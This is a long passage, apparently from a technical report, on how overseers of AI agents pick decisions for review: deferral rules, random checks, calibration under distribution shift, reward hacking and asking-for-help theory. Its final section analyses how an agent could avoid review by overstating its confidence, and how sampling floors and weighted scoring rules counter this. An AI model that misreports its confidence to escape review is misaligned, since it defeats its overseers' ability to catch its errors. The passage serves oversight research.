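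After deployment, the overseer gives no verdict on decisions the agent makes alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a mistaken estimate permanent. Suppose the agent is right on 70% of a certain kind of refund, and the company stops reviewing that kind once the estimated accuracy passes 80%. There is a 34% chance that the agent is right in all of the first three reviews. The estimate is then 100%, so the company stops reviewing these refunds and gets no further verdicts that could correct it.

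Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, avoid this by deferring as if the model's accuracy were the lowest that is still plausible given the completed reviews. Their method calculates this accuracy separately for each level of the model's confidence, which might be the number of its sampled answers that agree. Before the first review, the assumed accuracy is zero.

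Under the method's formula, in a run of 100,000 decisions, a level of confidence counts as 25% accurate if ten reviews have all found the agent right. After 100 reviews without an error it counts as 87% accurate, and after 1,000 as 98.6%. A level needs 63 such reviews to pass a threshold of 80%, and about 14,000 to pass one of 99.9%. Those 14,000 reviews would take fourteen weeks of the overseer's time for a single level. The method is therefore much better suited to frequent mistakes than to rare disasters.

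Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, rely on random checks instead. They define the value of support as the probability that help from a person, a tool or a source of information would materially improve on what the agent would do alone. They limit the missed-support error, the share of cases where help would have made a difference but the agent acted alone. They prove that asking for help whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold keeps this error within the limit with the fewest requests.

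The value of support is unknown in advance, and the system learns whether support would have mattered only when it requests it. The algorithm therefore uses an estimated score. It always requests support when the score is above the threshold, and does so with a small fixed probability, a sampling floor, when the score is below it. It then adjusts the threshold based on the results.

Suppose the random checks have a probability of 5% and the agent may miss 10% of the cases where help matters. Each such case found by a random check represents 20 cases, of which the agent would have missed 19. It may miss only 2 of the 20, so the threshold falls by 17 steps. When a case above the threshold turns out to have needed help, the threshold rises by a tenth of a step. These movements balance when the agent misses 10% of the cases where help matters.

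Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The method asked for help far less often than the model did when it decided for itself, and its missed-support error was similar or lower. The tests scored help only as mattering or not, so a missed correction to an email would count as much as a missed correction to a payment. Kiyani and colleagues note that the value of support could instead measure how much the help improves the result.

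### Sharing out limited capacity

Like conformal prediction, Kiyani and colleagues' method controls errors but not the number of reviews. In the running case, random checks alone would take nearly 5,000 reviews a week at a rate of 5%, and even at 1% they would use almost the whole budget of 1,000.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that an overseer who can review only 1% of decisions should get the 1% where the overseer's advantage, *q* − *p*, is largest, even if the overseer is better at everything. The paper's practical method raises the minimum advantage required for a review when the overseer has received more than the planned share of decisions, and lowers it as the excess clears.

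The overseer's advantage can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule therefore depends on how often the expert has recently been right.

Decisions sent for review may also have to wait. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the cost of the review. In the earlier refund example, with a $20 review and a $100 loss, the threshold was 80%. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and every ten minutes of waiting costs $4. The threshold stays at 80% when the queue is empty. If a new decision would have to wait for ten reviews and no others arrive later, the delay adds $40, so deferring costs $60 and the threshold falls to 40%. The agent would then handle a refund it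 has a 60% chance of getting right, although it would send the same refund to the overseer if the queue were empty.

In a test on medical exam questions with a small language model, taking the queue into account was essential to keeping costs low when the experts could not answer each question before the next arrived, but made no difference when they could. The method assumes that every error is equally serious and that the experts are always right, so it cannot identify decisions the overseer would judge badly.

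Choosing which waiting request to answer first is a separate problem. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask the person, or carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may gain from asking early, because the person can reply while it works. The best order depends on all the waiting questions together, so no method that scores each agent separately will always find it.

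Their own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They too assume that the person's answers are correct.

### Five decisions and one review

The selection rules can pick entirely different decisions from the same set. Suppose an agent is about to make the five decisions below, and the overseer can review only one. All the numbers are invented. The stated error chance is the model's output, and the last column is the chance that a review would correct an error if there were one.

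| Decision | Stated error chance | True error chance | Ensemble disagreement | Loss if wrong | Chance that review fixes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: email wording | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B: new kind of refund | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.9 |
| C: obscure technical choice | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.05 |
| D: deleting a backup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.9 |
| E: payment to altered bank details | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.9 |

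On average, a review prevents a loss equal to the true chance that the decision is wrong, times the loss the error would cause, times the chance that the review fixes the error. This assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

| Rule | What it ranks by | Choice | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty threshold | Stated error chance | A | 0.4 |
| Active learning | Ensemble disagreement | B | 1.1 |
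| Stated expected loss | Stated error chance × loss | C | 0.9 |
| Cost-sensitive deferral | Stated error chance × loss × chance of a fix | D | 9.0 |
| Perfect knowledge | True error chance × loss × chance of a fix | E | 162 |

An uncertainty threshold selects the email, where the agent is most likely to be wrong but a mistake hardly matters. Basic learning to defer, which counts all errors equally, also selects the email. Selecting by disagreement picks the new kind of refund, where the overseer's verdict may improve the approval predictor the most but would prevent little harm now.

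Ranking by stated expected loss picks the technical choice, which has the highest at 0.35 × 50 = 17.5, but a review would recover only 5% of that. Cost-sensitive deferral counts only the loss a review would recover, so it picks the backup, at 0.05 × 200 × 0.9 = 9.0. This is the best choice on the stated figures. The payment scores only 0.01 × 300 × 0.9 = 2.7 because the model's stated chance of error is 1%, while the true chance is 60%.

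Picking one of the five decisions at random would prevent an average loss of 34.7, more than any of the four rules would. That result depends on there being only five decisions, one of them a likely disaster. If the payment were one of 100,000 decisions and had a 1% chance of review, random selection would prevent an average loss of 1.6 on that payment.

Cost-sensitive deferral would pick the payment as long as its stated error chance was above 3.3%, even if that figure was inaccurate. A company could therefore assume an error chance of at least 5% for every decision, even when the model reports less. The payment would then score 13.5 and the backup would still score 9.0. But if the model reports less than 5% for nearly every decision, the company would in effect be reviewing the decisions where it has the most to lose, and if it had more than 1,000 of those a week, it would still have to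 choose among them.

Past reviews could also correct the estimate. If overseers had rejected 60% of earlier payments to altered bank details, a deferral function with the change in bank details as an input would learn to send such payments for review. Saketos and colleagues' method uses only confidence, so it would group the payment with thousands of sound decisions that had the same confidence. The deferral function could learn this pattern only after overseers had reviewed some of these payments. If two occur each week and each has a 1% chance of review, the first review will come after about a year on average.

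The other columns can be wrong too. If the company mistakenly valued the backup at 20 instead of 200, the backup's score would fall to 0.9, and cost-sensitive deferral would pick the payment, which scores 2.7. The payment is the best choice, but the method would pick it only because of the mistake.

### When the overseer cannot judge

Decision C, the obscure technical choice, has the second-largest expected loss of the five, but a review would barely reduce it and could even increase it. Out of 100 such choices, the agent alone gets 35 wrong. Reviewers would fix about 2 of these, but if they also overturned 10% of the right choices, they would spoil 6 or 7, leaving about 40 wrong. Learning to defer would therefore leave the choice to the agent, which is the better option but still means a 35% chance of losing 50.

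Better support for the overseer would change this. The company could bring in a specialist or first test the design on a copy of the system. If a review with such support fixed 60% of the errors, it would prevent a loss of 10.5, more than a review of the backup would. In Kiyani and colleagues' framework, support can also mean running code or querying a database instead of asking a person for a verdict.

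The overseer may also be able to answer a narrower question. Someone who cannot compare two database designs may still know how important it is to be able to switch later. If one design is much easier to replace, that answer could be enough to choose between them. As in Christiano's example of the two boxes, the overseer can give useful guidance without knowing which option will turn out best.

Even an unreliable verdict can be informative. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts look too inaccurate to pay for, but subtracting the error makes them useful. Their method learns such a correction for each expert. On four test datasets, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

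The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who is too cautious. Suppose the reviewer objects to 90% of bad technical choices but also to 60% of good ones. The reviewer's verdicts would be right only 57.5% of the time, while the agent is right 65% of the time, so the company would not defer under the rule *q* ≥ *p*. But an approval would lower the chance of an error from 35% to 12%, and an objection would raise it only to 45%. The company could let the agent go ahead with approved choices and investigate the others further.

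Montreuil and colleagues' method learns its corrections from the true outcome, which is available after every prediction, but a company may not find out for years whether a technical choice was a mistake. Correcting verdicts also lets a learned formula overrule the overseer. That is easier to justify if the formula predicts what the same overseer would conclude after more thought than if it replaces the overseer's standard with another. The company can check those predictions on a sample.

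If neither the agent nor the overseer can judge a choice well, the agent can postpone it. Running both database designs for a month might cost 5, while committing to one immediately has an expected loss of 17.5. The overseer does not need to understand either design to approve the delay.

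## Does a model still know when it is wrong on unfamiliar cases?

A model often fails to detect its own errors on cases unlike any it learned from, and it can stay confident when it is wrong. A confidence threshold set on old cases is not guaranteed to work on new ones. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some confidence scores stayed reliable when the cases changed and others failed, and asking for help at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate methods. Theorists have designed agents that provably avoid disaster by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. But the proofs assume that the agent can recognise such situations almost perfectly, and the agent may have to ask far more often than an overseer can answer.

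### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a company founded five years ago trains a simple classifier on its past refunds. Long-standing customers rarely cheat, so the classifier learns to add 0.6 to a score, z, for each year a customer has held an account. It converts the score to a probability that the refund is legitimate, 1/(1 + e^−z). For a customer of five years, z is 3 and the probability is 95%. If a forged record lists a 20-year-old account, z is 12 and the probability is above 99.999%, even though no account can be more than five years old.

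The classifier's confidence measures how far a case lies from the boundary between good and bad refunds, not how far it lies from the training data. The forged record is far from both, so the classifier is confident about it despite having seen nothing similar. Neural networks are more complicated, but training them to separate the answers in one dataset also does little to constrain their confidence on cases unlike that data.

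A model can become miscalibrated even when each case is familiar. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in every decision and is right on 99% of file edits and 63% of refunds. If three quarters of its decisions are edits and the rest are refunds, it is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If returns rise after a holiday sale and three quarters of its decisions become refunds, it is right only 72% of the time but still states 90% confidence.

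Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on the cases used to measure it. They found that language models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged, so good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

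*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an influential early study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019), tested many methods of estimating uncertainty on classification problems in which the data had shifted since training. Methods such as temperature scaling, which adjust a trained model's probabilities using familiar cases, fell short once the data changed. Some methods that average the predictions of several models did surprisingly well.

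### Ensembles that share a mistake

Averaging reduces only the mistakes that models make independently. Suppose each member's error has a part common to the whole ensemble, with variance S, and a part of its own, with variance I. The average of k members then has an error variance of

S + I/k,

but the disagreement between members reflects only I. If S is 0.04 and I is 0.01, the average is typically off by about 0.2, however many members there are. The members' predictions typically spread by only 0.1 around their average. An overseer who took that spread as the size of the error would underestimate it by half. If I were zero, the members would agree perfectly and be just as wrong.

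Shared mistakes matter especially in reward models, because an agent trained to earn a high reward learns to do whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is also a form of distribution shift, since the agent's later behaviour may look nothing like the examples people rated.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models that performed alike on familiar data could give very different rewards once researchers used them to train a language model. Ensembles therefore helped, and they helped more when each member was pretrained separately, as Gleave and Irving had suggested but not tested. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. For example, if every member of an ensemble that predicts approval overrates long, confident explanations, the agent will learn to write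 them and the members will still agree.

### Tests on current language models

Language models tend to be overconfident even without an obvious shift to unfamiliar cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Small models can be much more overconfident. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 14% of a set of maths questions correctly, with an average gap of 77 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

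Training can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. *Confidence Before Answering* found that probes and separate models trained to assess answers could improve calibration on familiar material, but the gains did not consistently hold for programming and factual questions outside the training data.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages or subjects and tested them in others. The best of its methods that need only one answer per question had a calibration error of 0.08 in new languages, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A close variant also worked well on familiar cases, but it did worse than raw token probabilities when it was calibrated on one kind of maths problem and tested on another. The variant relied on a relationship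 between token probabilities and the model's agreement with itself, and that relationship apparently changed from one dataset to another.

*CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, reports the most encouraging result. After training on maths problems, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were generally better calibrated than most alternatives on three sets of questions outside maths. Some competing methods had low calibration error but were poor at predicting which answers would be wrong, so a test of confidence on new cases has to measure discrimination as well as calibration.

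### A robot's requests for help

The guarantee behind a conformal threshold may also no longer hold when cases change, because it requires new cases to resemble the ones used for calibration. Suppose a threshold limits errors to 5%, and then a new kind of decision comes to make up 10% of the agent's work. If the agent is confidently wrong on all of these new decisions, the error rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, possibly without any increase in requests for review.

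In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested such thresholds on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The robot used π₀-FAST, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. An expert marked each step as needing help if the model's planned movement would not advance the task. The conformal method requested help when the entropy of the model's output exceeded a threshold meant to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

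Karli and colleagues also trained a small detector on the expert's labels. It tracked how several measures of uncertainty changed from token to token, whereas the conformal method reduced each step to one number. They tested both methods in familiar conditions and after moving the objects and adding new ones.

| Method | Conditions | Accuracy | Needed help requested | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
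| Conformal threshold | Familiar | 48.4% | 81.8% | 32.3% |
| Conformal threshold | Changed | 49.9% | 74.8% | 45.1% |
| Trained detector | Familiar | 88.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Trained detector | Changed | 68.6% | 42.7% | 72.8% |

The conformal method met its target in familiar conditions and missed it by about 5 percentage points after the change. It still requested help on three quarters of the steps that needed it, but the reported figures imply that it requested help on roughly 70% of all steps. Random requests at that rate would have covered about 70% of the steps that needed help.

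The change also does not explain the conformal method's low accuracy, which was just as low before. In familiar conditions, about 27% of steps needed help, so a robot that never asked would have been right on the other 73%, compared with 48% for the conformal method. Even then, the entropy score was a poor guide to when the robot needed help, and the method compensated by asking too often.

The trained detector failed in the opposite way. Most of its requests were still justified in the changed kitchen, but it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. An overseer who saw only its requests would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing steps.

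The choice of calibration labels mattered even more. Expert labels for every step are expensive, so Karli and colleagues also set the conformal threshold using only whether each attempt at the task succeeded. With this threshold, the robot requested 76% of the help it needed in familiar conditions but 10% in changed ones. Its accuracy in deciding whether to ask rose from 50% to 58%, because a robot that rarely asks is right whenever it needs no help.

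More varied training data helped in a harder test that used simulated tasks and a differently trained robot model. Detectors trained with step labels from the familiar kitchen flagged 39% of the failed attempts. Adding data from the changed kitchen raised this to 72%, and a detector trained on the simulation itself reached 91%. All these results come from one type of robot model, and the step labels depend on an expert's judgment of what counts as progress.

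### Moving the threshold as cases change

If a threshold goes out of date, the system can keep adjusting it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a person lists the plausible answers to a question, and an AI removes those it rates as unlikely and adds ones the person may have missed. One threshold governs removals and another governs additions.

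After each case, the system receives the true answer and moves one of the thresholds. Suppose the AI may remove the right answer in at most 5% of cases where the person listed it. With a step size η, each wrongful removal loosens the threshold by 0.95η, and each case without one tightens it by 0.05η. These movements balance when the AI makes one such error in 20 cases. The system needs no model of how the cases are changing, because a rise in errors automatically loosens the threshold.

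Noorani and colleagues prove that, after N cases, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(1 + 0.95η)/(ηN).

With η = 0.05, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.2 points after 10,000, regardless of the data. A larger η makes the system adapt faster but also makes the threshold fluctuate more.

In one experiment, people and an image classifier identified objects in distorted pictures. Thresholds set on mildly distorted images drifted from their targets when the images became noisier, while adjusted thresholds stayed close. The same happened when the people changed how many answers they listed. This second result matters for oversight because people may change how they work once they get used to an AI's help.

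The method needs the true answer in every case, and an overseer with a small review budget can't supply it. In the running case, the company could adjust a threshold using 1,000 randomly chosen reviews a week. After one week, the guarantee would still allow a deviation of 2.1 percentage points from a 5% target, which is 21 times the agent's actual rate of harmful decisions. If the company reviewed only low-confidence decisions, confident errors would never affect the threshold. Kiyani and colleagues' later method, described in the previous section, avoids that problem by also randomly checking decisions above the confidence cut-off.

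The agent can also meet a long-run average target while making all its errors in a row. After a change, it could get 50 consecutive decisions wrong and the next 950 right, and still meet a 5% target. That may be acceptable for small refunds, but it would not be for deletions.

### Handing over control in changed environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". The benchmark tests whether an agent can decide when to ask for help from an expert it has never worked with. The agent, called the novice, first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks alongside an expert able to do them. At every step, a coordination policy chooses which of the two takes the next action, so control can return to the novice later.

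The benchmark's 19 environments are 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks. The changes include larger mazes, harder game levels and blocks in new colours. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of the average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 100 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per step, so letting the expert take every step earns a net 5 points. If α is 1, it earns about zero. The overall score combines results for several values of α.

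Even a simple confidence threshold is hard to choose without an expert during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the handover on the training tasks, using the trained novice as the expert and a deliberately undertrained version as the novice. They test each candidate policy in this simulation and keep the one that scores best.

They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The methods fall into a few families:

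- fixed rules, such as always or never using the expert;
- random requests, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal;
- thresholds on the novice's output scores, or logits, from which one can calculate its top probability or entropy;
- Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar situations into a small sphere and treats anything far from the centre as unfamiliar.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests beat more sophisticated methods in several. One possible reason is that random requests sometimes hand over control when the novice is confident and wrong, which a confidence threshold never does. Methods that used the rehearsal collectively performed best in 14 environments, so the rehearsal seems useful for tuning a selection rule before an expert is available.

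Output scores did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores are often enough when the change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how its surroundings look. But the scores had this advantage in only about half the environments, so the result doesn't justify ruling out novelty detection elsewhere.

Danesh and colleagues tested what limited the methods by replacing parts of them with versions that had access to the real expert and test tasks. Choosing among the same candidate policies with perfect information helped little in most environments, but training a more flexible policy directly on the test tasks greatly improved results in 10 of the 19. Simple thresholds seem to miss patterns that a richer rule could use.

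In 15 environments, these specially trained policies did better when given the raw observation, such as the screen or camera image, than when given only the novice's internal activations or output probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire helpful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. This is a reason for overseers to select decisions for review based on the decision itself and its context, as well as the agent's confidence. But these policies had practised with the expert on the test tasks, so the comparison does not show that a new system could learn the same patterns in advance.

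The benchmark is also limited because its experts are programs that do not tire or misread a situation as people do, and because the penalty for asking them is the same throughout a test. It leaves out environments where the undertrained novice could not be made to resemble the real one closely enough, and the rehearsal often worked badly in those. The rehearsal also requires an estimate of how well the novice performs on the new tasks, which a company may not have when it sets its threshold.

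### What theory says about asking for help

If some mistakes are irreversible, a learning agent cannot safely try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is excellent or disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

The agent makes T decisions. For each one, it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of safety is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.99% safe on each decision therefore has only about a 0.005% chance of making 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

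Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as T grows, while the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. They assume what they call local generalization: advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most

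L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

Even under this assumption, an agent cannot achieve both goals in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking approaches zero has regret approaching 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

The proof uses a world with no pattern to learn. Situations are points on a line divided into sections, and each section has its own safe action, chosen independently. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With a million decisions, 30,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets advice about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 483,000 wrong choices. Each adds an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but together they cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 2%, compared with 100% for the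 mentor.

Plaut and colleagues then show that both goals are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (The formal condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of action the class can produce.) Their algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives every candidate policy a weight and asks the mentor at random, with a small fixed probability. Policies that disagree with the mentor's answer lose weight, and the agent chooses an action using the weights.
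2. Before acting, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action on an earlier request of this second kind. If none is close enough, it asks.

The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be, since the agent acts alone only when it has relevant advice from a similar case. Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule sends an unfamiliar case for review even when every plausible policy agrees on what to do. The random requests resemble a sampling floor, except that their probability shrinks as T grows.

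A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. These agents must also earn a high reward, since an agent could avoid every catastrophe by achieving nothing. Their average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and, as in the earlier result, the rate at which they ask for help approaches zero.

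### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes more. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%, then picks the plan whose worst-case result across those models is best.

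Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to a model of the world in which a backup of the archive exists and 3% to one in which it doesn't. At a pessimism level of 95%, the agent only has to consider the first model, so it may delete the archive. At 99%, it must also consider the second model, in which deletion is a disaster, so it looks for another plan.

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it also needs a mentor. To decide whether to ask for help, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It asks if the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin. If values range from 0 to 1 and the margin is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time when the mentor's apparent advantage is 0.3. The agent is therefore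 more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better, and it need not ask about uncertainty that doesn't affect the result.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of it asking the mentor approaches zero. They also show that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause an event that the mentor has not caused first. Designers do not have to describe the event in advance, but it must belong to a broad class they have allowed for. This result is close to what an overseer wants for dangers nobody has thought of.

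### Do the assumptions hold for real systems?

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This is plausible if the agent considers every model a computer could simulate, but then the calculations are intractable in general. A practical version would use a small ensemble of models. If they all share a mistake, the true model is not among them, and the worst case they predict can still be far too optimistic.

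Plaut and colleagues avoid that requirement but need a reliable measure of similarity. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to rate the two as very different. Small differences often matter this much in office work. The payment to altered bank details in the previous section may match hundreds of approved payments except for the account number. By most measures it would count as familiar, so the agent would pay it.

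The follow-up compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which remains a major open problem. The novelty detector in YRC-Bench had mixed results, which suggests that current methods are far from perfect.

The number of requests is another obstacle. With *n* features per situation, the first paper's bound on the share of decisions where the agent asks falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), and the follow-up's falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The table shows these quantities for a million decisions, without the bounds' constants.

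| Features | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 20 | 84% | 72% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a real agent might need far fewer requests. But every figure in the table exceeds a review budget of 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that their bounds barely improve on asking every time when there are many features. The internal representations of language models have thousands of dimensions.

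The mentor in these proofs also differs from a real overseer. In the first paper, the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers before the agent acts, whereas human reviewers change their standards, get tired and sometimes answer after the deadline. The agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee has little value if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

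The agent in both of Plaut's papers starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole range of situations by asking, which is a stricter condition than in real life. The follow-up suggests that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of requests. After a year of reviews, the company in the running case would have about 52,000 verdicts, and its agent could start by comparing each new decision with those. A new product line would still have no similar reviewed decisions, so the company could limit the agent to a few decisions a day there and review all of them until it had enough verdicts for comparison.

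## Can uncertainty be trusted when someone gains from avoiding review?

An agent's confidence score is a weak basis for choosing which decisions to review when the agent, or someone who can influence it, gains from avoiding review. An overseer can make honesty the agent's best strategy by reviewing some decisions at random and scoring the agent's confidence reports correctly, but this works only if the agent responds to such incentives. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, common ways of training language models encouraged overconfidence, and changing the rewards partly reversed it.

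### Three sources of false confidence

A model's confidence may be low when it makes an honest mistake on an unfamiliar case, but when someone gains from avoiding review, confidence tends to be high on the cases where review would do the most good.

An outsider can cause this by shaping what the agent reads. In the running case, a fraudster who wants the company to pay an invoice into a new account can write the email the agent processes. Crafted inputs can alter confidence scores, and *Nudgeability* (2026) found that switching from confident to doubtful wording changed how often models delegated a problem by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The change had little relation to whether the models could solve the problem alone. Penalizing the agent does not deter the fraudster, so the company needs to select decisions for review using facts the fraudster cannot disguise, such as a change of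 bank details.

Training can produce false confidence without anyone intending it. If the reward counts finished tasks and every question delays them, the agent learns to finish without asking.

A model can also misreport its confidence. It may be able to tell that it has a 15% chance of success and still report 85%, because confident reports have earned more reward. Better-designed rewards can reduce both misreporting and a learned reluctance to ask for review.

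### How much review deters a bad act?

Random review catches few harmful decisions, but the prospect of review can also change what the agent does. Suppose a bad act gains the agent g if nobody reviews it and costs the agent L if the overseer does. With a review chance of π, the act is worth

(1 − π) × g − π × L

on average. This is negative, and the agent does better to refrain, only if

π > g/(g + L).

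If g is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%, which equals the rate of uniform review the company's budget allows. The agent would then be indifferent, and a slightly larger penalty would deter it. If L is 9, the threshold is 10%, ten times the rate the budget allows.

The formula assumes the overseer recognises every bad act it reviews. If the overseer recognises only half, the threshold doubles, from 1% to 2% in the first example.

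Penalties are also limited, because the harshest thing the company can do to an agent is retrain or retire it, while the gain from a bad act has no such limit. If the penalty L cannot exceed 99 and an act would gain the agent 99, only a review chance above 50% will deter the agent. The decisions from which an agent could gain the most therefore need the most review, however confident the agent is about them.

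If reported confidence sets the chance of review, the agent can choose that chance. Suppose the company reviews every decision with a reported confidence below 80% and no others. An agent planning a bad act can report 95% and avoid review, so no penalty can deter it. The sampling floor that keeps the variance of estimates under control also limits how far the agent can lower its chance of review by misreporting.

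But the floor has to be high enough to deter the bad act. If the company spends half its budget on low-confidence decisions and half on a floor, a decision reported with high confidence has a 0.5% chance of review. With g = 1 and L = 99, the bad act is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 to the agent. The reviews reserved for low-confidence decisions don't deter the agent, because it avoids them all by reporting high confidence.

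### Making honest reports pay

The company can score the confidence reports themselves, as well as punishing bad acts. The Brier score gives each report a penalty of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the reported confidence and *o* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, reporting *p* gives the lowest average penalty, and any other report raises that average by (*q* − *p*)². Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

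The property fails if the company scores only the decisions it reviews and chooses them partly by the agent's reported confidence. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right, and the company reviews every decision with a reported confidence below 80% and 1% of the others.

| Reported confidence | Chance of review | Average penalty when reviewed | Average penalty over all cases | After dividing by the chance of review |
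|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.0036 | 0.36 |

The agent can cut its average penalty by almost 99% by overstating its confidence, because it then usually avoids being scored. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the same problem for experts who advise on a choice. Ordinary proper scoring rules do not make these experts truthful if the decision maker sees only the outcome of the option it picks.

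Dividing each penalty by the chance of review solves the problem. The chance cancels, as it did in the correction formula for random review, so the honest report again has the lowest average penalty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves a general version of this result, provided that every possible action has some chance of being taken. For reviews, this means every report must leave some chance of review, so the method needs a sampling floor. The division also removes an agent's incentive to understate its confidence to attract reviews, which could arise if the company gave points for good reports instead of penalties for bad ones.

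The weighted penalties can be very large. If an agent reports 95% confidence in a wrong decision that has a 1% chance of review, it loses 0.9025/0.01, or about 90 points, when the decision is reviewed. A simpler method is to score only the reviews that the company draws at random for the floor. The reported confidence doesn't affect that draw, so honesty is the agent's best strategy even without weights, but the company gives up the information from its other reviews.

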